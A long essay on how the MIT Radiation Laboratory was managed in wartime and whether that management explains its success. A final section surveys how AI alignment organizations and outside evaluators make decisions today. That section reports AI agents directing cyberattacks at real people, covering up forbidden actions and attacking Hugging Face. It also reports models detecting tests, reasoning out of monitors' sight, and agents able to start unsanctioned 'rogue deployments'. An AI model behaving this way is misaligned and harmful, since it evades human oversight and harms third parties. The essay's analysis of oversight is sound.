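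A week was a quick response, but the complaint is surprising for a laboratory that was almost three years old and had more than 1,700 employees. Some of its scientists knew more about British radar after one lecture than about their own country's. Nobody had been hiding the information, but the group leaders heard it at their meeting, and everyone else apparently depended on what their own leader remembered to pass on.

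### Money that rarely decided anything

Alfred Loomis's committee set limits on the laboratory's budgets, so Greenstein exaggerates in writing that the laboratory had "unlimited budgets." In the spring of 1941 it nearly lost its staff because their salaries were not guaranteed. After that, the laboratory seems to have decided few technical questions on the basis of money.

The Radiation Laboratory spent nearly $4 million a month in 1945, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, or about $3,400 for each scientist and engineer. That was more than a junior physicist earned in a year; Ramsey's university post had paid about $2,700. At that rate it made no sense to keep anyone waiting for permission to buy an inexpensive part.

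MIT also didn't wait to make purchases, and Compton admitted that the government never repaid it for some of them. Compton's vice-president, MIT's lawyer and the head of its office for outside contracts negotiated overheads, wage scales and patents with the government, which spared the researchers most of that work.

A laboratory with plenty of money can start two approaches without first choosing between them. But no budget could produce more experienced microwave physicists in 1942, so the Steering Committee still had to make the hardest decisions, about which projects got them.

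### Crowding and urgency

In 1940 a physicist with a question for another section walked across the room. By early 1942 the staff worked in five places totaling 111,000 square feet, or about 220 square feet per employee. DuBridge says the laboratory had half a million square feet at the end of the war, which is less than 130 per employee. MIT tried to keep people close together. It joined one new building to its neighbor with an overpass. Compton objected to renting more rooms around Cambridge and pressed for another large building on campus, which was ready in early 1944. But the flight-testing group moved to an airfield at Bedford that May, and by the end of the war the laboratory had a dozen field stations around the world. Hackaday reports that the staff held weekly conferences with distant colleagues by teletype, a machine that sent typed messages over a wire.

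Quick decisions also tended to favor urgent requests. DuBridge wrote in Henney's volume that it was "always a struggle" to give long-range research its proper place when there was so much pressure to finish equipment for immediate use. An officer who needed a radar next month had an argument that anyone could follow in a minute, while a physicist who wanted to study how waves behave in a metal pipe had a harder case to explain and could lose the same argument every week. Part of the solution was the laboratory at Columbia, which also worked under Rabi. The leaders deliberately kept it apart from the demands for equipment at MIT, so they no longer had to defend its research against each new urgent request.

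### Did decisions stay fast?

Very few of the laboratory's decisions have a date at both ends. These six do, at least roughly:

| Question | Employees at the time | Time until somebody acted |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to buy a truck for the automatic-tracking radar, after a successful roof test on 31 May 1941 | about 150 | A month at most |
| How to reorganize the laboratory after Pearl Harbor | over 400 | About three months |
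| Whether Stever would go to London | 500 to 1,700 | One telephone call |
| Whether to open a branch in England, under discussion there in August 1943 | 1,700 to 2,700 | One or two months |
| Whether to give the staff a full account of American radar, in September 1943 | 1,700 to 2,700 | A week |
| Whether to publish the laboratory's technical knowledge as a series of books, proposed by Rabi in the fall of 1944 | over 2,700 | About eight months |

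Six cases can't establish a trend, and people are more likely to remember a prompt answer than a question nobody answered. Still, staff size does not explain why some decisions took longer than others. DuBridge took three months to reorganize a laboratory of 400 or 500 people, and one week to arrange a lecture when the staff was about five times as large. The lecture needed only DuBridge and a speaker, while the reorganization affected everybody's job and the group leaders debated it at length.

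The books took so long partly because the leaders put them aside during the heavy fighting of the winter of 1944–1945. They took the idea up again in late spring, Ridenour became editor in May, and work began around 1 June. Arranging publication took longer. The Government Printing Office had to agree to a commercial publisher, three publishers made offers, and McGraw-Hill did not sign the contract until 14 November. Ridenour wrote that arranging publication was far more troublesome than organizing the writing, because nobody had done anything like it before.

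Hackaday quotes DuBridge as saying that the laboratory became "more controlled by non-scientific elements" toward the end of the war, though too late to harm any important work. Hackaday gives no source for this or for DuBridge's remark about organization charts, which comes from the same passage. In his account in Henney's volume, DuBridge makes no such complaint and praises the flexibility of MIT's administration, but that was a public tribute to the people who had paid for the laboratory and housed it.

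If the quotation is genuine, it is unclear whom he meant. In 1944 and 1945 he had to deal with the draft authorities and with OSRD's instructions to start closing down. The armed services also had a much larger presence at the laboratory. The Navy's office there grew to about thirty officers, and by early 1945 some fifty officers a day were visiting. Scientists could ask them what the services needed instead of writing to Washington, which saved time, but talking to them also took time.

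The clearest case of a slow decision began earlier and had little to do with administrators. Stever worked on the 1.25-centimeter radar in 1942, before he left for London. He told Bryant that people were already beginning to learn that water vapor absorbed the wavelength they had picked, and that there was some thought of changing it. That would be several months before the spring of 1943, when Purcell remembered his radar's range getting worse. Stever believed they did change the wavelength a little. They did not change it enough to avoid the absorption, and the equipment was just getting into production when the war ended.

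## How far its management explains the laboratory's success

Admirers of the laboratory often credit its success to its management. Baxter puts "highly flexible and effective administration" first among his reasons in a passage quoted by Gross and Sampat, ahead of fundamental research, better components and close contact with the armed services and the British. The American Interest's *All That DARPA Can Be* (2015) goes further, ranking the way Alfred Loomis and his colleagues organized the work above the radar technology itself.

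Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. The Radiation Laboratory succeeded.
2. DuBridge and the Steering Committee governed it by sharing authority among working scientists, delegating technical choices and passing information around freely.
3. Governing it that way helped to cause the success.

Few people dispute that the laboratory succeeded, though historians disagree about how much particular radars mattered. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar 2019), a Harvard dissertation on postwar air defense, calls the high-powered MEW largely irrelevant to the war effort. That seems too harsh, because the radar was used to direct fighters on D-Day. The account of how DuBridge governed is reliable about who reported to whom, but has much less detail about what the Steering Committee did with any particular project.

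The claim that the laboratory's management caused its success is doubtful. Testing it properly would require seeing what the same physicists built under different management, with the same magnetron, money and war. Success also makes an organization's habits look wise in hindsight. If the laboratory had failed, historians might describe DuBridge's willingness to listen as weakness, and the overlapping powers of the component and systems groups as a muddle.

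It makes more sense to ask how much worse the laboratory would have done under ordinary management. Asking what percentage of its success came from management makes little sense. Suppose, very crudely, that a laboratory's output equals the number of its good physicists multiplied by the share of their time that goes into useful work. With 1,000 physicists and a share of one half, the output is 500. Halving either one cuts the output to 250, so neither accounts for a fixed part of the 500.

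### The other causes

Without Britain's magnetron, DuBridge would have had little to manage. The British visitors also helped choose the first three projects, so the physicists didn't have to work out what an air force at war needed. But the magnetron can't explain why the laboratory did better than others that had it, such as Ridenour's rivals in gun-aiming radar.

Money explains the laboratory's later years better than its first. The laboratory detected its first radar echoes before it could guarantee salaries. OSRD's spending then rose from $6.2 million in fiscal year 1940–41 to $142.5 million two years later, according to Gross and Sampat. The laboratory could not have worked on so many radars at once without ample funding.

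The supply of physicists is a more serious rival explanation. By October 1941, OSRD's research already involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists, according to a count from the agency's administrative history cited by Gross and Sampat. When OSRD ranked its programs for scarce scientists and materials, radar was near the top. People of that quality might have produced good radar under several kinds of management. But the leaders were partly responsible for the quality of the staff. Recruits such as Gerald Tape came because they trusted the people already there.

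Industry supplied things that no amount of good management in Cambridge could have replaced. Bell Telephone Laboratories, General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and Sperry Gyroscope provided components and exchanged technical staff with the laboratory from the beginning. The physicists at first expected to hand a rough working model to a manufacturer and let it take over. Gross and Sampat, drawing on Guerlac, describe how much more it took:

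- Companies sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about a set and prepare drawings.
- They built and tested prototypes before setting up a production line.
- Hundreds of subcontractors had to train their own engineers, and some even had to invent new ways of packing and shipping the parts.

By the last years of the war, a manufacturer's engineers often worked on a radar from start to finish, and the laboratory's researchers followed it into the factory. This needed both industry's contribution and good management by the laboratory, so it is hard to say which to credit.

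The war made the laboratory easier to manage. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's chief colleagues, wrote in 1947 that "human beings outdo themselves when their friends and relatives are facing battle." Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, an earlier version of their study, note that he thought the "ordeal of battle" produced more cooperation than was normally possible in peacetime. A director whose staff all want the same thing has fewer quarrels to settle, and those who lose them have less reason to leave. The war also created a customer that would buy good radars by the thousand.

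Finally, radar was a problem that physicists could solve in five years. Gross and Sampat describe the work after the magnetron arrived as mostly applying and refining technique. Designers learned something from each set that they could use in the next one. OSRD gave equally urgent problems in medicine to equally able people, and their results were much less consistent.

Money, urgency and talent were not enough on their own. Germany had all three for its V-weapons, the V-1 flying bomb and the V-2 rocket. Galison (1988), in *Physics Between War and Peace*, puts their cost at over $3 billion, one and a half times that of the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb. The Germans launched more than 3,000 V-2s from September 1944 but still lost the war. Bush ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets because he thought it was more likely to be ready in time. That is evidence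 that choosing the right projects matters a great deal, but Bush made the choice in Washington, so it is not evidence that DuBridge's management explains the laboratory's success.

### Laboratories run differently

Three other wartime laboratories had many of the same advantages as DuBridge's but different arrangements at the top.

| Laboratory | Who stood above the director | Director | What it produced |
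|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation Laboratory | A civilian committee and MIT | Lee DuBridge, a physicist | Almost half of American wartime radar |
| Los Alamos | An Army general | Robert Oppenheimer, a physicist | The first atomic bombs |
| Telecommunications Research Establishment | A British government ministry | A. P. Rowe, a government scientist | Much of Britain's airborne radar |
| Radio Research Laboratory, Harvard | A civilian committee and Harvard | Frederick Terman, an engineer | Equipment for jamming enemy radar |

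Los Alamos is the best evidence that a laboratory could succeed without the Radiation Laboratory's independence. General Groves, who commanded the whole bomb project, had authority over Oppenheimer. Inside the laboratory, Oppenheimer governed with a board that included his division leaders, much as DuBridge did with the Steering Committee.

Los Alamos also had more formal outside review at the start. According to Seidel's *Oversight committee formed as Lab begins research*, Conant persuaded Groves to appoint a committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer from MIT, and assured him that scientists were used to such things. The committee reported on 10 May 1943, while workmen were still building and equipping the laboratories. It endorsed most of the physics but found that the scientists had badly underestimated the engineering work, which would require more than doubling the staff. John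 Manley, one of the physicists, recalled that they had expected to buy a gun from the military that could drive two pieces of nuclear material together. No existing gun fired fast enough and was also small and light enough for a bomber.

The outsiders on the Lewis Committee criticized Los Alamos most for its purchasing. The University of California was buying supplies through an office in Los Angeles, and the committee called its procedures "unduly slow and cumbersome." The project then opened purchasing offices in New York and Chicago. The Radiation Laboratory had avoided this weakness because MIT bought supplies so readily.

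At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer gave his scientists some of the same freedom that Rabi gave Purcell's group. Most of them thought the practical way to set off a bomb was the gun method, which fires one piece of material into another. Seth Neddermeyer wanted to try implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the material inward from all sides. Edwin McMillan, a physicist who went with him to an explosives station in Pennsylvania, recalled that there was a lot of skepticism and that Neddermeyer began without any particular official recognition. In 1944 Los Alamos found that the gun method would not work for plutonium, and implosion became the basis of the bomb it tested in New Mexico in July 1945.

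Los Alamos and the Radiation Laboratory did not discover the same good habits separately. Oppenheimer had asked Rabi and Bacher how to organize Los Alamos, and Bacher became one of his division leaders. *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021), a technical history, finds that many leaders of the implosion work came from NDRC and OSRD, from projects they paid for, or on the recommendation of their leaders. Los Alamos is therefore evidence that having a general in charge did not ruin a laboratory of this kind, but not that unconnected people would have chosen the same methods.

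The Telecommunications Research Establishment was the main British radar laboratory, first at Swanage and later at Malvern. Its staff were civil servants under a ministry, an arrangement close to the one Bush and DuBridge thought unsuitable for bold research. Yet it designed H2S, the bombing radar the Americans set out to improve with H2X. Its supply of talent was similar to the Radiation Laboratory's. *Sir John Adams* (2011), a biographical article about a later director of the European physics laboratory CERN, lists John Cockcroft and Bernard Lovell among the establishment's staff and advisers. Adams worked there under a physicist from Cambridge University's Cavendish Laboratory, in a group developing switching tubes and diodes for three-centimeter radar, parts that American physicists were also struggling with at that wavelength.

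Rowe, the establishment's superintendent, held open meetings on Sundays, which the staff called Sunday Soviets. Senior officers and officials came and argued with the scientists about what the air force needed and what radar could do. Even a junior physicist could contradict an air marshal, which rank would normally have prevented. DuBridge got much the same contact between radar's users and its designers through resident officers, visits and radar committees in Washington.

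The British case makes the university contract and civilian independence look less important than Guerlac's phrase "scientific republic" suggests. It fits the idea that frank discussion between scientists and users helped, since both laboratories had it. But both also had the magnetron, excellent physicists and armed forces that desperately needed radar. They traded designs and people throughout the war, so each owed some of its success to the other.

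Terman's laboratory at Harvard is the closest comparison. After it split off from the Radiation Laboratory, it had the same sponsor and stayed in the same city, but engineers ran it and its secrecy was much stricter. Gross and Sampat say that it grew to about 800 people, and that by 1945 the military had bought $300 million worth of jamming equipment.

If Terman's people had designed all of that equipment, it would come to $375,000 per employee at the laboratory's peak. The $1.5 billion of radar that originated at the Radiation Laboratory comes to about $385,000 per employee. Terman's figure is too high because other laboratories designed some of the jammers. Sales also depend on what an army needs, as well as on the quality of the equipment. Even at half that amount, Terman's laboratory would hardly look like a failure. An engineer could evidently run a productive laboratory of this kind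 with a staff of engineers and much less openness toward its neighbors.

All of these laboratories succeeded, which limits what anyone can learn by comparing them. If one of them did well without a certain habit, the habit was not essential. It may still have helped, but only a comparison with failures, which people seldom choose as models, could show how much. *Challenging to innovate*, an article from the University of North Carolina's Kenan-Flagler Business School, presents radar as a successful "grand challenge" but points out that not all such efforts succeed. Someone who studied only the successful ones would find urgency, freedom and talented scientists in nearly all of them, and could easily conclude that these are enough to produce success.

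One partial failure came after the war. Volmar describes how the Army Air Forces set up a research station in Cambridge to keep important Radiation Laboratory people from scattering. The scientists brought their wartime ideal of research with them and openly resisted attempts to turn the station into an ordinary government laboratory. By 1947 the new Air Force had two practically independent electronics centers, the one in Cambridge and a larger one inherited from the Signal Corps. They worked on similar problems, and the Cambridge group's fights with administrators left officials knowing less about its work.

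Volmar concludes that the anti-bureaucratic methods of Bush's circle worked only while the pressure of total war kept their conflicts with the military under control. The Cambridge station suggests that capable people and a taste for autonomy are not enough. But besides lacking the pressure of war, the station was chronically short of money. DuBridge had gone to Caltech and Wheeler Loomis had returned to Illinois, so the scientists had also lost the two people who had protected them from Washington. The station's quarrels could therefore also be evidence that good management matters.

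### What Gross and Sampat found

Gross and Sampat have studied OSRD more systematically than anyone else who compares it with modern research programs. They compiled data on all of its more than 2,500 contracts from the official records in the National Archives. The agency spent over $536 million on research, and ten universities received 61 percent of it. To explain how the agency worked, however, they relied on published histories and on case studies of radar, atomic fission, penicillin and malaria.

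The penicillin and malaria programs are useful comparisons because the same agency oversaw them during the same war. OSRD's medical committee backed two ways of making penicillin. Drug companies learned to grow the natural drug in bulk and were making nearly 650 billion units a month by June 1945. Nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture tried to synthesize it. Some of the scientists promised results in months, but the program shut down without succeeding. In the malaria program, researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds on animals and helped to develop chloroquine, which became a revolutionary treatment after the war. It came too late for the soldiers, who took atabrine, a German drug already on the market before the war.

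The difference probably had more to do with chemistry than with management. Nobody knew penicillin's structure at the start, and better management would not have revealed it. DuBridge was lucky to take over a problem whose main scientific obstacle had just been overcome.

Gross and Sampat also found that OSRD varied its methods. It concentrated radar in one laboratory because the parts of a radar depend on one another, but spread the malaria work among many firms and universities that could test compounds separately. When some people proposed dividing up the Radiation Laboratory, NDRC decided that this would make it less efficient and create security and coordination problems. According to Guerlac, whom they cite, these objections did not necessarily apply to some kinds of fundamental research. His exception matters to anyone who wants to copy the laboratory, because its central organization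 suited equipment whose parts had to fit together.

In a separate paper, *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat used data on every invention that OSRD funded and found that the wartime research helped to set off clusters of high-tech industry across the country, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s. A summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, adds that growth seemed concentrated in counties that had already been patenting more heavily in the same technologies before the war.

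This is the best statistical evidence that OSRD's spending had large effects, but it is of little use for judging DuBridge. The data record where OSRD-funded inventions came from, but not who sat on a laboratory's committee or how its director handled a disagreement. They therefore can't distinguish between two laboratories with equal funding and opposite styles of management.

On copying the wartime methods, Gross and Sampat are cautious. They think the methods suit acute crises, in which losses grow quickly unless somebody contains the problem and many different pieces of research are urgent at once. Several other conditions helped OSRD:

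- The armed services were a large customer that could say what it needed and put the results to use.
- Bush could go directly to the President, and the senior leaders already knew and trusted one another.
- OSRD was a new agency with few inherited rules and what amounted to an unrestricted budget.
- Everyone expected the emergency to end, which made it easier to get support for unusual arrangements.

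They warn that coordination may be unproductive or even harmful without a customer like that or close links between projects, especially when managers have little time. They consider OSRD a better model for the research problems of the COVID-19 pandemic than for climate change, where the users are countless private firms and households with different needs. Even the pandemic differed from OSRD's situation in important ways, they say, because politics was more divided and research ability had spread much more widely since 1940.

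### The witnesses

Most of the evidence about DuBridge's management comes from people who had reason to think well of it. Guerlac had access to records and people soon after the events, but he worked for the laboratory he was writing about. DuBridge's summary report and Baxter's history were official accounts too. Aaserud, Bryant, Goodstein, Hoddeson and Nebeker recorded franker interviews, but between 1978 and 1993, 33 to 48 years after the laboratory closed.

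These sources are also not fully independent. Gross and Sampat's account of radar relies on Baxter and Guerlac, and Greenstein's memoir relies on DuBridge's own recollections. Praise for the laboratory's administration that appears in five books may therefore come from two or three men who ran it.

Other people hardly appear. Tape is almost the only leader of a canceled project whose account is easy to find, and he had moved on to a good job. Historians recorded few, if any, of the women who assembled circuits, the technicians Wheeler Loomis refused a raise, or the engineers who never got to lead a group because they knew none of DuBridge's friends. A study of how well a laboratory handles refusals should include people it refused, though some of them may have admired the place as much as Purcell did.

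Remarks that did the speaker no credit deserve more trust. Purcell took the blame for the 1.25-centimeter wavelength, and Wheeler Loomis admitted how much the laboratory had lost in the fight over automatic tracking. Neither man had an obvious reason to make the laboratory look worse than it was.

Galison studied the physics departments at Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and Stanford through a different kind of evidence, the memoranda that physicists wrote during the war about what they wanted afterwards. He calls it an open question whether the lessons physicists drew from the war were the real reasons for their success. They drew some of those lessons early. In July 1944 Henry Smyth of Princeton proposed a cooperative laboratory for about 100 physicists, in a building like a factory, with movable partitions and no paneled office for the director. Galison sees Los Alamos as the model for it.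 Los Alamos did not test a bomb until a year later, so Smyth was recommending its way of working before anyone knew whether it would succeed.

Galison argues that the wartime laboratories became "guiding symbols," meaning agreed plans for what to do next. Physicists used them to design new laboratories and to ask for far more government money than they had ever received. They also wanted that money without tight control, which gave them a reason to emphasize freedom when they explained their success. In 1945 John Wheeler, another Princeton physicist, hoped that a survey of his field would prove that scientists in "free association" planned research better than any central government authority. He may have been right, but he reached this conclusion before doing the survey.

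Bush emphasized different lessons for different purposes. Shortly after the war he called OSRD a "richly suggestive guide for other undertakings." In his 1945 report to the President on peacetime science, he warned against carrying over wartime methods. Gross and Sampat attribute the warning partly to his fear that the government would try to micromanage civilian research.

### Where management made a visible difference

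A few decisions can be judged more firmly because it is fairly clear what the alternative was. Without the guarantee of salaries in the spring of 1941, for example, the staff might have broken up. But the credit for that guarantee belongs to Compton and MIT, not to DuBridge's committee.

The 1942 reorganization is better evidence that DuBridge's management contributed to the laboratory's success. Shared component groups let the laboratory work on nearly fifty radars with the few good receiver designers it had. This argument rests on the number of radars and designers rather than on anyone's memory of how congenial the place was. A capable manager elsewhere might have reached the same solution, but some of the laboratory's own leaders had wanted a separate team for every radar.

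The work on automatic tracking is close to a controlled comparison. Rival wartime programs also had the magnetron and good engineers, but only DuBridge's laboratory backed the design that beat the others. Ridenour's talent explains much of the result, but a laboratory that required experts to agree before it spent money would have stopped him in 1941.

Leaving technical choices to the specialists had mixed results. It worked well when the LORAN group changed its frequency, because the group had first measured how the new waves behaved. It worked badly when the physicists at Columbia settled on 1.25 centimeters, because they learned about the absorption at that wavelength only afterwards.

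## How alignment organizations make decisions today

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend and to find out whether they do. Some work on training models to be honest and avoid harm. Others test finished models, build monitors to catch bad behavior, or study the computations inside a model to explain its behavior, which is called interpretability research. Much of this work happens at the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR and Transluce also do some of it. The companies control the models, so everyone else needs their permission to study the newest ones.

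### Size and authority

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In June 2023, Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce that became the institute, found only one full-time researcher on advanced AI in the department. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. It tests companies' models and advises ministers, but the companies cooperate voluntarily, and the institute has no legal power to stop them from releasing a model.

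METR measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they could be. It can examine a company's unreleased models only on terms the company accepts. It can't stop a company's project, so its influence depends on what it publishes and whether the company listens.

Reliable headcounts for the companies' own alignment teams are hard to find. Anthropic's alignment team describes two main kinds of work on its web page, *Alignment*. It develops training methods and data to make the company's model, Claude, helpful, honest and harmless, and it tests whether Claude stays that way. The same team therefore helps make and judge the product, which is one reason to want outside evaluators as well.

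The clearest recent example of a pause came from a chief executive. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Pausing general release is a smaller step than stopping work on the models, because a company can still train them and use them internally. It is unclear what part the alignment team played in the decision, or whether it could have forced a pause that Amodei opposed.

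### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured, to use over those four years.

People often shorten this promise to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, but the company was still buying more. If its total had grown tenfold, the promised amount would have been only 2 percent of the new total. Alignment researchers need computing power to train models and run experiments on them, so a team without enough has to wait or choose smaller experiments.

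Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests, that the team's share never came close to 20 percent, and that nobody had clearly defined how to calculate the share. These accounts come mostly from people who had reason to be unhappy with OpenAI, and it is uncertain how much computing power the team received. But a promise is difficult to enforce without an agreed way to measure it, especially when the person asking has to compete with teams building products.

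OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams and put John Schulman, one of its co-founders, in charge of alignment work. Schulman left in August 2024 for Anthropic, where Leike had already gone.

OpenAI's board also created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on it at first. That September it became an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, with the power to delay a model's release over safety concerns. Its members oversee safety work rather than do it, so the committee could not replace a research team. But it had formal power over releases, while the Superalignment team had depended on executives even for its computers.

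### Two interpretability teams change direction

Anthropic's interpretability team used to have a very ambitious main goal, which was to break a neural network into parts that people could understand and then describe how those parts produce the model's behavior. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The update, published on 3 December 2026, describes a change that had taken place over the previous year.

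Part of the reason was technical. Fully explaining a model was proving very difficult, while tools that translate its internal activity into text were improving. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

The company also needed the team's help with two immediate problems:

- Safety researchers often catch bad behavior by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more than earlier Claude models without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Looking inside the model might reveal what the text leaves out.
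- Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what was going on inside a model when it did these things, which its visible output might not explain.

The team kept some basic research, including work on how a model's training affects its behavior in new situations. Lindsey explains the change in some detail but does not say whether the team's leader, the researchers together or the company's executives made the decision. It is also unclear whether anyone argued for keeping the old goal and how many people had to change projects.

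A team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Smith, Nanda and colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. They also wanted to work on problems where their skills gave them an advantage, and to measure progress by experiment. The post has eight authors, which suggests much of the team supported the change.

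Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), the day after the post appeared. He began with work by Anthropic's interpretability team on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. That question had an obvious practical use, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only for the test. Nanda said this work had influenced his thinking, so the two teams' agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently. It still suggests that the difficulty was more than one manager's impatience.

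Anthropic has documented at least one other safety decision more fully, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company already paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to help with something its safeguards should block. On 19 February 2026, it set a goal of having its own method by 1 January 2027 for finding jailbreaks in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method was to be at least as good as all the outsiders' efforts combined.

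Anthropic said in advance that it would compare its own findings with those of outsiders and write a report, though it expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It then built an automated system and compared it with outsiders' searches of its biological-weapons safeguards, made between 20 April and 11 September. It counted the goal as complete on 6 October and removed it from its list of current goals on 19 October. Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, so this was hardly independent oversight. But outsiders can at least check the decision against a test the company had published nearly eight months before.

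### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators had much less freedom as recently as November 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company reviewed and approved its assessors' publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. One contract required the assessor to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything.

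METR negotiated better terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a trial in February and March 2026. The companies let it examine their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They could not veto the report, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also admits that its judgment was affected by the need to stay on good terms with the companies. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions.

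In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access." OpenAI soon set out four areas for them to examine and seven principles for their work. The principles included giving the company time to fix a problem before the evaluators published it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

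By late November, outsiders' rights varied considerably:

| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 | Usually models intended for release, with deeper access when a test needed it | Approval before publication |
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | The most capable internal models | Redactions and a right to withdraw silently, but no veto |
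| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Employee-like access for six people | Redactions, but no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months, with restricted access | Redactions, and limits on publishing what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks with a handful of models | Redactions, and no published results on internal-only models |

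METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the most generous of the three later ones. Anthropic gave METR's staff workspace, equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence would help attackers or competitors if it were public. The company's solution was to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. It also said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine.

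Anthropic had no veto over its independent evaluators, as the French technology site Clubic reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it could still withhold evidence from readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The evaluators wrote that they could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had removed most of what they found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

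METR could at least tell readers about the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers could therefore see where the argument was missing evidence, but they couldn't judge that evidence. Some of it had several plausible interpretations, so someone else with the same data might have reached a different conclusion.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire, an interpretability company. METR's first task was to look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks. METR would decide what to investigate within that run.

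Goodfire's findings were mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he welcomed the program as a whole and thought the partners credible, but argued that the program fell short of Altman's promise.

One of the evaluators, Transluce, agreed about the access, which its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI had to approve the people Transluce sent, and it decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal would have some downside for OpenAI.

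Transluce can also escalate a disagreement, first to a contact at OpenAI and then to the executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that is not enough, it can raise the matter with the committee directly. The committee will receive the full findings, including any that OpenAI removes from the public version. This is a useful right, but the committee decides what to do with the findings, and Transluce has no power under its published terms to stop a training run or a release.

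The rules on talking to staff matter because employees know about problems that an outsider would not think to look for. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the broad task of finding out whether models try to undermine the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. But if an employee tells Apollo Research something relevant, Apollo Research can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it in another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

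Employees without advance approval can contact Apollo Research, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about a manager might well decide not to contact Apollo at all. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more employees, that no standards existed yet for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both sides.

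### AI agents as added staff

Headcount is becoming a worse measure of how much work these companies do, because AI agents now do part of it. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a code editor, to carry out tasks with many steps and little human direction. A company can add agents much faster than it can hire researchers.

Managing AI agents brings new risks. In its trial with the four companies, METR examined whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment," running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents in early 2026 could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

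A team of agents can also do worse than one agent even when none of them has a harmful goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested this with five Claude models. In their main experiment, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

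The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because no program could catch 95 percent of the sepsis cases and stay within the budget. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms. A perfect program that stayed within the budget could have treated only 14 of the 28.

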